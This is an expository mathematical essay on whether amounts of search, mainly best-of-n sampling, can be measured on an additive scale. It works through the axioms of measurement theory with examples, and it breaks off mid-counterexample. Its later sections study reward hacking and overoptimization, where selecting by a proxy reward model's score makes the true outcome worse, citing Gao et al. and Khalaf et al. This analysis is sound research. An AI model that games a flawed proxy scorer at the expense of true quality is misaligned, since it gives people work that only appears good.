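# When more search makes outcomes worse: which axiom of additive measurement fails?

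## What would it take to measure search on one additive scale?

Extensive measurement is the theory of quantities that add, such as length, mass and duration. It starts with objects that people can rank and combine without numbers, and gives the conditions under which each object can be assigned a number so that higher-ranked objects get larger numbers and the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. For example, people can rank rods by length and lay them end to end, and two one-metre rods combined this way make a two-metre rod.

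Search is any process that generates possible answers and picks one. A chess program searches when it looks through moves, and a language model (a program that generates text) searches when it drafts fifty solutions to a problem and returns the one that a second program rates highest. Engineers treat search as a quantity. They pay for it by the unit and usually expect more of it to give better answers, but sometimes it gives worse ones. Adding a weight to a heap never makes the heap lighter, so ranking amounts of search by their results must break at least one of the conditions that weights obey. Which condition it breaks determines how much of the idea of "an amount of search" remains usable.

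### Measuring without a ruler

Someone without a ruler can still compare the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side, and combine the rods by joining them end to end. An equal-arm balance compares two weights, and putting them in the same pan combines them. Binder (2018), in *Non-Anomalous Semigroups and Real Numbers*, starts from little more than comparison and combination and arrives at the real numbers. In symbols, a ≽ b means that a ranks at least as high as b, a ≻ b that a ranks strictly higher, and a ∼ b that the two tie. The combination of a and b is a∘b, and the operation ∘ is usually called concatenation.

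The numbers come from counting copies. One rod, u, is the unit, and there are as many exact copies of u and of the rod a as needed. If 8 copies of a in a line are longer than 11 copies of u and shorter than 12, then a is between 11/8 and 12/8 of a unit, or between 1.375 and 1.5. If 16 copies of a are between 23 and 24 units long, the lower bound rises to 1.4375. Each doubling of the number of copies halves the gap between the bounds, and Binder's construction uses this same doubling.

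All this works only because the lengths of rods follow certain rules. A line of rods has the same length however the rods are grouped, and the longer of two lines stays longer when both are extended by the same amount. Hermann von Helmholtz set out assumptions of this kind in 1887, and Otto Hölder published an improved version in 1901. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) traces modern measurement theory back to the two of them.

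### The conditions

A set of objects, a ranking and a concatenation together form an extensive structure when they meet the following conditions.

| Condition | In symbols | For rods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | a ≽ b or b ≽ a (or both); if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c | Every pair has a verdict, and the verdicts never run in a circle. Ties are fine. |
| Associativity | (a∘b)∘c ∼ a∘(b∘c) | It makes no difference which joint comes first. |
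| Monotonicity | a ≽ b exactly when a∘c ≽ b∘c | Adding the same rod to both sides, or removing it from both, never changes the verdict. |
| Positivity | a∘b ≻ a and a∘b ≻ b | Joining on any rod at all makes a longer one. |
| Archimedean condition | for any a and b, enough copies of a joined together rank at least as high as b | No rod is infinitely longer than another. |

These conditions must hold if an additive scale exists. Suppose f gives each object a positive number such that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≽ b, and f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b). Since f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when f(a) + f(c) ≥ f(b) + f(c), it follows that a ≽ b exactly when a∘c ≽ b∘c, which is monotonicity. Positivity holds because f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a) whenever f(b) is above zero. So if even one trio of objects violates monotonicity, no additive scale exists for that ranking and operation.

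Violations of the Archimedean condition are harder to detect. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the condition as not directly testable. If a million copies of *a* still fall short of *b*, two million might be enough.

Textbooks state positivity in different ways. Narens and Luce, like Hölder before them, require a∘b to rank above both a and b. Luce and Suppes require only that a∘a rank above a, so that doubling an object gives more of it. For rods the difference doesn't matter, because Binder proves that the two versions are equivalent when the ranking and the operation satisfy the other axioms. The proof starts from b∘b ≻ b. Putting a in front of both sides gives a∘b∘b ≻ a∘b, and cancelling the last b on each side leaves a∘b ≻ a.

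But both steps use monotonicity, which is one of the axioms that may fail for search. Suppose a search's results improve with every extra draw, except that three draws do worse than two. Doubling the number of draws always helps (two beats one, four beats two, six beats three), so this search satisfies the doubling version. It fails the more demanding version, which requires that adding anything gives more, because adding one draw to two makes the results worse. Search therefore needs the more demanding version.

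Many presentations include a further condition, solvability: if a ≻ b, there is some c small enough that a still ranks above b∘c. Narens and Luce class it as structural, meaning that it limits the theory to a convenient family of cases, and additive numbers can exist without it. It matters here mostly because its failure could be mistaken for a failure of additivity. When search comes in whole draws, two draws outrank one, but adding even a single draw to the one makes two. Solvability therefore fails, although counting draws is still an additive measure. The limit on how many draws anyone can pool doesn't rule out an additive scale either. Pan balances also collapse under enough weight, as Narens and Luce point out, and later versions of the theory allow for combinations that exist only up to some limit.

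### Hölder's theorem, and what "unique up to the unit" means

The result that connects all this is named after Hölder, though he never quite stated it. Michell and Ernst (1996) translated the first part of his 1901 paper in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*, and Michell says in the introduction that the gist of the theorem is only implied, in the footnotes. Hölder was studying continuous quantity. He assumed that there is no smallest magnitude and that the magnitudes have no gaps, and from his seven axioms he derived both the Archimedean condition and the fact that a + b = b + a. His main theorem was that every ratio of two such magnitudes can be expressed as a positive real number.

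Whole draws do have a smallest magnitude, namely one, so Hölder's own axioms do not cover them. The modern form does. *Notes on Extensive Measurement*, a handout based on the 1971 treatise by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, gives it as an if-and-only-if. A ranking and a concatenation have a function f with

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≽ b, and f(a∘b) = f(a) + f(b),

if and only if they satisfy weak order, associativity, monotonicity and a stronger Archimedean condition. The stronger condition concerns head starts. If rod a is one millimetre longer than rod b, and the line of b's gets a head start of one metre, the line of a's must catch up eventually, and after a thousand copies it does. This version makes solvability unnecessary. Positivity enters as a separate clause: it holds exactly when all the numbers are above zero.

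The numbers are also unique up to the unit, meaning that if f works, so does f multiplied by any positive constant, and nothing else does. Someone measuring in metres and someone measuring in feet agree on every length once they know the ratio between the two units. Measurement theorists call such a scale a ratio scale, because whether one thing is twice as long as another doesn't depend on the unit. Luce and Suppes contrast it with everyday temperature, where the zero is arbitrary as well as the unit, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ranking without concatenation determines the numbers even less, since any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well.

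### Search as a candidate

The simplest search to test against these conditions is best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an algorithm that draws n candidates independently from the same source, scores each one, and returns the candidate with the highest score. The search budget is n, and the obvious way to combine two budgets is to pool them, so that n∘m = n + m.

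The score is the number the search maximises. For language models it usually comes from a reward model, a second program trained to rate answers. The true outcome is how good the chosen answer is by the standard that matters, whether or not the search has access to it. Khalaf and colleagues call the two the proxy reward and the true (or gold) reward. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study a case where the distinction is especially clear, because answers are either correct or incorrect but the search uses only the reward model's scores. They also warn that performance need not keep improving as n grows.

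The result of a single best-of-n run depends on luck, so one ranks budgets by their average results. Khalaf and colleagues use the average true reward of the chosen answer, and Yano and colleagues use the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Both measures are numbers, so ranking budgets by either one guarantees weak order, meaning that any two budgets can be compared and the comparisons never form a cycle. Other methods, such as asking a panel which of two budgets produced the nicer answer, don't guarantee this.

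Budgets can first be ranked by average score. Extra draws can never lower the top score in a batch. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a convention that Khalaf and colleagues adopt for their theory, the average top score of n draws is n/(n + 1): 0.5 for one draw, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three. This average always rises with n, so bigger budgets always rank higher, and n itself is an additive scale. Additive measurement uses the scores only to rank budgets, so the scores themselves don't have to add (0.5 and 0.5 do not make 0.67).

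When draws are pooled, a budget of n is n single draws combined, so any additive f must satisfy f(n) = n × f(1). This makes n the only serious candidate for the scale, apart from the choice of unit. If f is positive, the budgets must rank in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no exceptions or ties.

When the same budgets are ranked by true outcome, a larger budget can rank below a smaller one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one draw gives a correct answer 50% of the time, ten draws 62% and a hundred draws 41%. The order from the top is 100, 10, 1 by score, but 10, 1, 100 by true outcome. The number of draws, n, is therefore a valid scale for the ranking by score but not for the ranking by true outcome, even though the draws and the pooling are the same in both.

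### Optimization power in bits

There is another well-known proposal for putting a number on search, and it measures something different. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested looking at how small a target the search has hit. Take the outcome it achieved, find the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and convert that share to bits:

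optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes ranking at least as high as the one achieved).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. If the search achieves the second best, two of the eight rank at least as high, so the share is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would be worth 3 bits and the worst 0. When outcomes are not equally likely, the probability of doing at least this well without search replaces the share. To rate a whole way of acting rather than one result, one averages the bits over the results it might produce.

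The choice of default can be contentious, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing it is basically the entire problem. For best-of-n, the natural default is a single draw.

The measure depends heavily on which ranking is used. Suppose the candidate that came second of eight by score is seventh of eight by true outcome. Ranked by score, the search exerted 2 bits. Ranked by true outcome, seven of the eight outcomes would have been at least as good, so the search exerted log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. Both figures are correct for the same run.

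Bits also measure where a search ended up, and are a poor guide to how much searching it took. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader complained that the metric leaves out the number of trials, and a later one proposed keeping "power" for the result and "effort" for the work. The complaint seems to describe the metric fairly, but it isn't really an objection, since Yudkowsky told another commenter that he was not trying to measure how hard a space is to search by any particular method. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best world imaginable and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the two outcomes score very different numbers of bits.

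Bits also don't add when search budgets are pooled. The best-scoring of 7 draws has, on average, one eighth of the score distribution above it, which corresponds to 3 bits. If two such batches are pooled, the best of 14 has on average one fifteenth above it, which is 3.9 bits rather than 6. Bits do add across unrelated tasks. If a search lands in the top quarter on one task and the top eighth on an unrelated one, the chance of doing at least that well on both by luck is 1/32, which corresponds to 5 bits, the sum of 2 and 3.

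### Three choices behind every diagnosis

We can therefore check whether search violates positivity only after choosing the objects, the ranking and the operation. Changing any one of these can change the answer.

The effect of the choice of ranking is easiest to see outside search. When two vessels of gas are mixed, the mixture ranks above either one by mass. By temperature it ranks between them, and if both were at 20 degrees, so is the mixture. Narens and Luce use mixing gases in fixed proportions as their physical example of an operation that respects the ranking but is neither positive nor associative. The two rankings that recur for search are by the search's own score and by the true outcome, and whether the first should count as a ranking of search at all is disputed.

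Whether search can be measured additively also depends on the objects being measured. The objects above were budgets, such as "ten draws", judged by their average result. They could instead be particular batches of candidates already drawn. When two such batches are joined, the top score of the joint batch is the higher of the two top scores, so adding a weak batch to a strong one produces a tie with the strong one. Positivity therefore fails when batches are compared by top score, even if the scorer is flawless.

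Pooling combines two searches by having one scorer choose from all their candidates. Suppose instead that the scorer picks a winner from each search separately, and someone who can judge the true outcome chooses between the two. This changes how the draws are combined but not how many there are, and the second search can then never make the result worse than the first alone would have, however faulty the scorer is.

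### Two meanings of "monotone"

Papers on search also use "monotone" to describe the shape of a curve, which has little to do with the axiom. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, the average true reward is either monotone in the amount of search or has exactly one turning point. A monotone curve in this sense can be one that only rises or one that only falls. The axiom is about what happens to a comparison when the same thing is added to both sides.

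A curve can be monotone in the loose sense and still violate the monotonicity axiom. Suppose a curve rises up to five draws and is flat from then on. It is monotone in the loose sense because it never turns down. Yet two draws outrank one, while adding four draws to each side gives six and five, which tie, so the axiom fails. A curve that falls at every step satisfies the axiom but violates positivity. For example, one draw beats two, and after four more draws on each side, five still beat six. It is safer to call curves rising, falling, rise-and-fall or fall-and-rise, and to keep "monotonicity" for the axiom.

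## What does the failure of each axiom look like, and what survives it?

Suppose five extra draws improve the results of a small search but worsen those of a large one. This rules out an additive scale, because such a scale would give five draws one fixed value, which cannot be both positive and negative. The same conclusion follows from the axioms without any numbers, and the axioms also show which condition has failed.

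### The sign lemma

If associativity and monotonicity hold, anything that helps from one starting point helps from all of them. In symbols, if a∘c ≻ a for some a, then b∘c ≻ b for every b.

For pooled budgets, where order makes no difference, the proof takes two steps. Adding b to both sides of a∘c ≻ a gives a∘b∘c ≻ a∘b. Removing a from both sides then leaves b∘c ≻ b. Monotonicity permits both steps, and associativity makes the brackets unnecessary.

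If order might matter, the proof first compares c∘c with c. Adding c on the right of both sides of a∘c ≻ a gives a∘c∘c ≻ a∘c, and cancelling the a on the left leaves c∘c ≻ c. Binder's proof about doubling, which builds on earlier work by Alimov, then shows that c improves everything it is combined with.

The argument also works with ≺ or ∼ in place of ≻, so every object has a sign, meaning that it always helps, always hurts or never makes a difference. Colonius (1978), in *On Weak Extensive Measurement*, calls a structure with this property sign consistent and sorts its objects into positive, negative and null.

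The lemma implies that if the same addition helps one search but not another, associativity or monotonicity fails. Pooled budgets are whole numbers under ordinary addition, which is associative, so monotonicity must fail. This holds even if the ranking is cyclic, because the proof for budgets doesn't use transitivity.

### Which curves satisfy monotonicity

Now let c be a single draw, so that each step along the curve of true outcome against search budget adds one draw. By the lemma, the curve can satisfy monotonicity only if it rises at every step, falls at every step or stays flat throughout.

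All three shapes satisfy the axiom, because adding the same number of draws to two budgets never changes which is larger. Every other shape violates it, including a curve that rises steadily except for one dip.

On a single budget axis, positivity implies monotonicity but not the reverse, because positivity allows only rising curves. "Positivity fails" is a rather uninformative diagnosis, since it is true of every curve that turns down anywhere, whether or not an additive scale survives.

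### A search that is best at two or three draws

To illustrate these failures, suppose the scores of individual candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a candidate with score u has true value 12u²(1−u). This value is zero at the lowest score, rises to about 1.78 at a score of 2/3, and falls to zero at a perfect score. An essay grader that rewards length might behave a little like this if essays improve with length up to a point and the longest are mostly padding.

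For the top score of n draws to be u, one candidate must score u and the other n − 1 must score less, so the top score has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average true value of the chosen candidate is then

12n ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁺¹(1−u) du = 12n (1/(n+2) − 1/(n+3)) = 12n / ((n+2)(n+3)).

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

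With a hundred draws, the average is down to 0.11. The candidates the scorer finds now score very close to perfect but are nearly worthless.

Positivity requires every added draw to strictly improve the yield. It fails at the third draw, which leaves the yield at 1.20, and again at the fourth, which lowers it to 1.14.

Monotonicity fails too. Two draws are better than one (1.20 against 1.00), but adding three draws to each side reverses the order, so five are worse than four (1.07 against 1.14). An extra draw helps when there is already one, makes no difference when there are two and hurts when there are three, which the sign lemma forbids.

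Adding a draw can also break a tie. One draw and six draws have the same true outcome, 1.00, but with one more draw each, two draws yield 1.20 and seven yield 0.93. Two weights that balance can replace each other in any heap without changing its total weight, which justifies giving them the same number. Two equally good searches can't replace each other this way, because the next draw may improve one and worsen the other.

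An additive scale would fail even if it allowed negative numbers. One draw ties with six, so any additive f would need f(1) = f(6) = 6 × f(1), which means f(1) must be zero. But f would then assign zero to every budget, even though two draws are better than one.

Only the ranking survives. It still shows that two or three draws are best, and any relabelling that preserves the order leaves the peak in place. It doesn't show whether the sixth draw does more damage than the fifth. Luce and Narens (1981) call scales of this kind "far too weak to be useful for measurement", because quantities such as a rate of change do not survive a permissible relabelling. The figures 1.20 and 1.07 contain information about rates only if someone has already measured true value on a separate scale, and pooling search budgets contributes nothing to that measurement.

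The loss of monotonicity is also hard to repair by generalising the theory. Luce and Narens (1985), in *Classification of Concatenation Measurement Structures according to Scale Type*, drop associativity, positivity and the Archimedean condition and still recover a good deal of measurement. They keep only the ordering and monotonicity, so even this wider theory does not cover budgets ranked by a curve that rises and then falls.

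### A search that never helps

If the scores stay the same but a candidate with score u has true value 1−u, the scorer ranks the candidates in reverse order. The average top score of n draws is n/(n+1), so best-of-n yields an average true value of 1/(n+1). Each extra draw therefore makes the result worse on average, with a true value of 0.50 for one draw, 0.33 for two and 0.25 for three.

When outcomes always get worse with more draws, positivity fails for every pair of budgets, but monotonicity still holds. An additive scale, f(n) = −n, also exists. It gives larger numbers to higher-ranked budgets, and the numbers for two and three draws, −2 and −3, add up to −5, the number for five draws.

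An additive scale can take negative values without losing anything of substance. Binder notes that reversing every comparison in an ordered structure gives another structure of the same kind, with every theorem reversed to match. Ranking these budgets by harm, with the most harmful at the top, therefore gives an ordinary extensive structure in which n draws do n units of harm. Luce and Narens say that positivity only restricts an additive scale to positive numbers. Binder's embedding theorem, which places structures without infinitely close objects inside the real numbers, already covers negative objects. The scale is also as unique as the one for length.

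Positive and negative objects can also occur together. If people attach sandbags and helium balloons to a basket on a weighing scale, each sandbag makes the basket heavier and each balloon makes it lighter by a fixed amount, whatever is already attached. The search equivalent would be a mixture of x useful draws and y harmful ones with the value x − y. Some draws make the outcome worse, but an additive scale with positive and negative numbers still exists.

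### "Never helps" and "sometimes does not help"

Positivity is a claim about all pairs of objects, so a single exception refutes it. That exception shows only that some addition fails to give more. "More search never helps" is a far stronger claim, because it covers every addition from every starting point.

Luce and Narens call a structure negative if every combination ranks below both of its parts. A structure that isn't positive need not be negative. In the example with the peak, doubling one draw improves the result and doubling two draws makes it worse, so the structure is neither positive nor negative.

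If monotonicity held on a single budget axis, an extra draw that failed to help at one budget would fail to help at every budget. Observed best-of-n curves often rise before they fall, so extra draws help at some budgets and hurt at others, which monotonicity would rule out.

The two claims also need different evidence. A single case where more search gives a worse outcome, such as ten draws doing worse than nine, is enough to refute positivity. Testing whether an additive scale is also ruled out requires making the same addition from another starting point and checking whether its effect keeps the same sign.

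A constant sign is still not proof of monotonicity once there is more than one kind of search.

### When more always helps and there is still no additive scale

Suppose a search budget consists of x hours spent proposing ideas and y hours spent checking them, and its value is x + y + 2xy. The 2xy term is included because each activity makes the other more valuable. Pooling two budgets adds the hours of each kind separately, so (3, 0) and (2, 0) make (5, 0).

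Three hours of proposing are worth 3, and two hours of checking are worth 2, so (3, 0) ranks above (0, 2). Adding two hours of proposing to each changes the first budget to (5, 0), worth 5, and the second to (2, 2), worth 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. This reverses the ranking, so monotonicity fails.

The other axioms hold. Values are numbers, so the ranking is a weak order. Adding hours is associative, any extra time of either kind raises the value, and enough copies of any budget overtake any other. Every object is positive in Colonius's sense, so the structure passes the sign test, but it has no additive scale because monotonicity fails. This cannot happen on a single budget axis, where positivity implies monotonicity.

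More than a bare ranking survives here. Doubling the value and adding 1 gives

1 + 2(x + y + 2xy) = (1 + 2x)(1 + 2y),

so ranking budgets by value is the same as ranking them by this product, or by log(1 + 2x) + log(1 + 2y). Proposing and checking each have a scale of their own, and the two scale values add up across the two kinds of search. They don't add within one kind: an hour of proposing contributes log 3, while two hours contribute log 5 rather than log 9.

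Narens and Luce review the theory of such cases, known as conjoint measurement. It applies to objects with two or more components, such as portions of food that an animal receives after various delays, and does not require a way to join whole objects together. Its basic requirement is independence, which means that the ranking on one component is the same at every fixed level of the other. The example meets this requirement, since more proposing is better at every level of checking. But independence alone does not guarantee an additive form, and some interactions between two kinds of search do not factor as neatly as this one.

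### When the ranking runs in a circle

The ranking can also fail by itself. Suppose that every search earns points on three tests, and that combining two searches adds their points test by test. One search ranks above another if it is ahead on more tests than it is behind. Take three searches:

- A earns (1, 2, 3).
- B earns (2, 3, 1).
- C earns (3, 1, 2).

B beats A on the first two tests, C beats B on the first and third, and A beats C on the second and third, so the ranking is a cycle. No numerical function f can represent it, because f(B) would have to exceed f(A), f(C) exceed f(B), and f(A) exceed f(C).

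The other conditions all hold. Giving two searches the same extra points doesn't change the difference between their scores on any test, so monotonicity holds. Every search adds points on all three tests, so a combination outscores each of its parts on all of them. Enough copies of any search outscore any other search on every test.

There is no longer a single ranking, but each test still has its own additive scale, and comparisons on which all three tests agree never form a cycle. Comparisons of budgets by average true outcome never form a cycle either, but people's comparisons of real search results might.

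### Saturation

In many searches, results level off rather than improving forever or getting worse. Whether this is a problem for additive measurement depends on whether the results reach the ceiling or only approach it.

Narens and Luce describe how speeds combine in relativity, where the speed of light, c, is the upper limit. If a spacecraft moves at speed u and fires a probe forwards at speed v relative to itself, an observer at rest sees the probe move at (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). Two speeds of 0.5c therefore combine to 0.8c. Adding speed always increases the total, the total never reaches c, and all the axioms hold. An additive scale therefore exists, but it is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of u/c rather than speed itself. Values on this scale add exactly, and the value for light would be infinite.

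Ranking best-of-n by average score gives a similar result. The average top score s = n/(n+1) stays below 1, and s/(1−s) recovers n. The additive scale can survive even when the curve looks nearly flat, as long as each extra draw still raises the average score.

Monotonicity fails whenever results rise to a ceiling and then stay flat, because two amounts of search that were strictly ranked can become tied when the same extra search is added to both. For example, a program that looks one move ahead in a chess position with thirty legal moves has nothing left to examine after the thirtieth. Monotonicity fails if its results improve with each move up to that point and then stay the same.

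Saturation is a milder failure than the peak, and a weaker form of the axiom separates the two. Colonius requires only that if a ranks at least as high as b, then a∘c ranks at least as high as b∘c. Adding the same thing to both sides must preserve the ranking, but removing it need not. A saturating curve satisfies this condition because adding draws can shrink a difference to a tie but never reverse it. The rise-and-fall curve violates it because two draws beat one, but after adding three to each, five lose to four.

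Colonius uses the weaker axiom to build what he calls weak extensive measurement. The numbers still add and never contradict the ranking, but two objects may share a number even if one ranks above the other. This doesn't help with saturation, where the ranking has too many ties. If budgets of 30 and 31 steps tie, they must share a number, so one more step must be worth zero, which makes every budget worth zero too. The axiom that accompanies the weaker monotonicity also rules out saturation, because it requires enough copies of any positive object to rank strictly above any given one, and nothing ranks strictly above a finished search.

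A different extension of the theory does help. Luce and Marley showed in 1969 how to measure when some combinations are undefined, and *On a bounded version of Hölder's Theorem* (Falmagne, 2018) notes that their axioms do not require arbitrarily large objects. For the chess program, we can treat thirty moves as the largest budget and leave any pooling beyond it undefined. The number of moves examined is then an additive scale on the remaining budgets.

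The same cut would work for the example with the peak, but it would leave only budgets of one and two draws and discard the part of the curve that anyone worried about excessive search wants to measure.

### Averaging

Suppose that instead of adding one search to another, someone combines them by running both and flipping a fair coin to decide which answer to use. If one search gives a correct answer 40% of the time and the other 80%, the combination does so 60% of the time, which is better than the weaker search alone but worse than the stronger one.

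The pattern looks like what the sign lemma forbids. Sharing answers with a partner that succeeds 60% of the time raises one search's success rate from 40% to 50% but lowers another's from 80% to 70%, so the same addition helps from one starting point and hurts from another. Monotonicity still holds, because the better of two searches stays better when both share answers with the same partner.

Associativity fails when searches combine by averaging. Combining the 40% and 60% searches first and then adding the 80% search gives 65%, halfway between 50% and 80%. Combining the 60% and 80% searches first and then adding the 40% search gives 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%. The results differ because the last search added gets half the weight. The sign lemma needs both associativity and monotonicity, so a change of sign does not by itself show that monotonicity fails when searches might combine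 by averaging, as the brightness of lights seen with two eyes seems to.

Averages still support measurement, but on a different kind of scale. Luce and Narens show that the operation (x + y)/2 leads to an interval scale, like that of everyday temperature. One can then say that the gap between two searches is twice the gap between two others. Narens and Luce credit the general theory to Pfanzagl in 1959, who assumed bisymmetry in place of associativity. Bisymmetry is the condition that (x∘y)∘(u∘v) ties with (x∘u)∘(y∘v). Coin flips satisfy it because each of the four searches gets a quarter of the weight in both groupings.

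An averaging operation cannot satisfy both associativity and monotonicity unless all objects tie. Luce and Narens state this in passing, and it follows quickly from the sign lemma. Averaging an object with itself changes nothing, so x∘x ties with x. If both axioms held, the lemma would then make every object null, meaning that joining it to another object leaves that object's rank unchanged. For any b and x, b∘x would tie with b because x is null, and with x because b is null, so b and x would tie with each other.

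Mixing water is an associative form of averaging, since the final temperature doesn't depend on how the pourings are grouped, but it violates monotonicity. One litre at 60 degrees is warmer than ten litres at 50, yet when each is poured into ten litres at 10 degrees, the first mixture comes to about 14.5 degrees and the second to 30. The order reverses because the larger quantity counts for more. This is why the examples of averaging in measurement theory specify fixed proportions. A batch of candidates judged by its average quality will likewise violate monotonicity when pooled with other batches of unequal size, even though no one selects anything.

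Associativity can also fail without any averaging. Narens and Luce report that if all the other conditions for an extensive structure hold, numbers can still represent the structure, combined by some rule other than addition. Adding to a combination then always increases its value, but that value depends on how the parts are grouped.

An additive scale also cannot represent the order of searches. Brainstorming and then refining the best idea is different from refining first and brainstorming afterwards, but both get the same value because f(a) + f(b) equals f(b) + f(a). Binder derives from his other assumptions that order does not matter. Falmagne objects to theories that derive this by assuming that objects can be arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small, because human and animal senses do not work over such a range. He instead makes it a separate axiom that experimenters can test. Order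 makes no difference when draws are pooled, but it matters when a search has stages.

### Tie-breaks and infinitely small advantages

The Archimedean condition can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose every search solves at least one problem, and people rank searches by the number of problems solved, using tidiness points only to break ties. Searches A and B each solve one problem, but A earns one tidiness point and B earns none, so A ranks above B.

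If A's advantage over B had a size, enough copies of A would make up for any head start. But if the copies of B start with one solved problem, then after a thousand copies of each, the A side has solved 1,000 problems and earned 1,000 points, while the B side has solved 1,001 problems. B is ahead and stays ahead however many copies are added. The plain Archimedean condition holds, because enough copies of any search overtake any other, but an additive scale also requires the stronger condition about head starts, which fails here.

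Colonius's weak measurement fits this case well. The number of problems solved is additive and never reverses the ranking, and A and B share the number 1. He proves that under his axioms two objects share a number exactly when the difference between them is infinitely small in this sense. He recommends the weaker scale partly because proving that no such pairs exist is often extremely difficult or even impossible. The tidiness points can be kept in the same scale by using the nonstandard real numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely small quantities. Narens and Luce credit Narens with showing in 1974 that additive measurement with these numbers works without the Archimedean axiom.

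### Failures, symptoms and what remains measurable

| What fails | Symptom | What can still be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity alone, because more never helps | Every addition makes the result worse, from every starting point | An additive scale with negative numbers, unique up to the unit |
| Positivity alone, with mixed signs | Some additions always help and others always hurt | An additive scale with numbers of both signs |
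| Positivity and monotonicity, on a rise-and-fall curve | The same addition helps from one starting point and hurts from another; tied budgets separate after the same addition | The ranking and the position of its peak; an additive scale only for budgets up to the peak |
| Positivity and monotonicity, through saturation | Differences shrink to ties but never reverse | An additive scale up to the point where the ceiling is reached |
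| Monotonicity alone | More always helps, but adding the same thing to both sides reverses a comparison | The ranking, and sometimes a separate scale for each kind of search |
| Weak order alone | Comparisons run in a circle | Each component separately, and comparisons on which all components agree |
| Associativity and positivity, through averaging | A partner helps weak searches and hurts strong ones, and grouping changes the result | An interval scale, if the average uses fixed proportions |
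| The stronger Archimedean condition alone | A repeated advantage never makes up for a small head start | A coarser additive scale that ignores tie-breaks |

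## When does picking the best-scoring candidate make the true outcome worse?

As n grows, best-of-n first improves the true outcome and then worsens it if a high score is a good sign for most candidates but a bad sign at the very top. For example, an employer who hires the most confident of three applicants will mostly avoid the unprepared ones, but one who chooses the same way from three hundred may well hire a fraud.

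To see how one scorer can do both, rank all possible candidates by score, and let Q(u) be the average true outcome of candidates that outscore a share u of the others. The winner among n draws sits at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true outcome of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula. A single draw gives every part of Q equal weight, but with 64 draws, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

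The second draw helps exactly when score rank and true outcome are positively correlated, because V(2) − V(1) = ∫ Q(u)(2u−1) du, which is twice their covariance. After n draws, the next one changes the selected candidate only if it outscores all the others, which happens with probability 1/(n+1). The true outcome then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner and the new one. When n is large, both winners are near the top of the score ranking, so only the slope of Q there matters. A small search can therefore improve the true outcome while a larger one makes it worse, if the true outcome generally rises with score but falls among the highest-scoring candidates.

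Small searches rarely reach the highest scores, so they rarely reveal a scorer's faults there. Suppose two scorers have the same Q except in the top share δ of scores. Gui and colleagues show that the two scorers' results for n draws differ by at most nδ times the range of true outcomes. If δ is 0.1%, the results for ten draws differ by at most 1% of that range. So a curve that is still rising at a hundred draws could fall at ten thousand.

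### The first measurements

Researchers had seen this effect often but rarely measured it, because human judgments of the true outcome are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

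Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original model's. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly as the square root of this divergence and then declined. They also tested reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to produce high-scoring answers instead of choosing among its answers. Per unit of divergence, reinforcement learning raised and then lowered the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence.

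For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the density above and equals ln n − (n−1)/n. It is 1.40 for ten draws and 2.05 for twenty, so it is not additive: pooling two budgets of ten draws doesn't double it. But it rises with every draw, so plotting results against divergence instead of n changes only the horizontal spacing of the curve, and the peak still occurs at the same n.

### How often can the curve turn?

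Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that such curves turn at most once. Their Theorem 1 covers any search method with a single strength setting θ, which for best-of-n is the number of draws, treated as continuous. If pθ(x) is the density of the chosen candidate's score x, the theorem has three conditions:

- More search favours higher scores. For θ₁ < θ₂ and x₁ < x₂, pθ₁(x₁)·pθ₂(x₂) > pθ₁(x₂)·pθ₂(x₁). Mathematicians call this strict total positivity of order 2.
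- The function ψ(x, θ) = ∂ log pθ(x)/∂θ is continuous in x and rises strictly with x.
- The true reward has an upper and a lower limit. Adding a constant then makes it non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Its ψ is 1/n + ln u, which is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above. A little more search therefore moves probability from candidates below that rank to candidates above it.

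The proof starts from the slope of the curve, which is the average of the true reward multiplied by ψ. The true reward is never negative, so this product changes sign only once as the score increases. Karlin proved that averaging a function over densities of this kind cannot add sign changes. Khalaf and colleagues use this theorem to conclude that the slope changes sign at most once, so the curve has at most one turning point.

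The last step fails because Karlin's theorem applies to one fixed function, whereas ψ, and therefore the product, changes with n. As a counterexample, suppose an answer is correct exactly when its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%. Best-of-n is then correct with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

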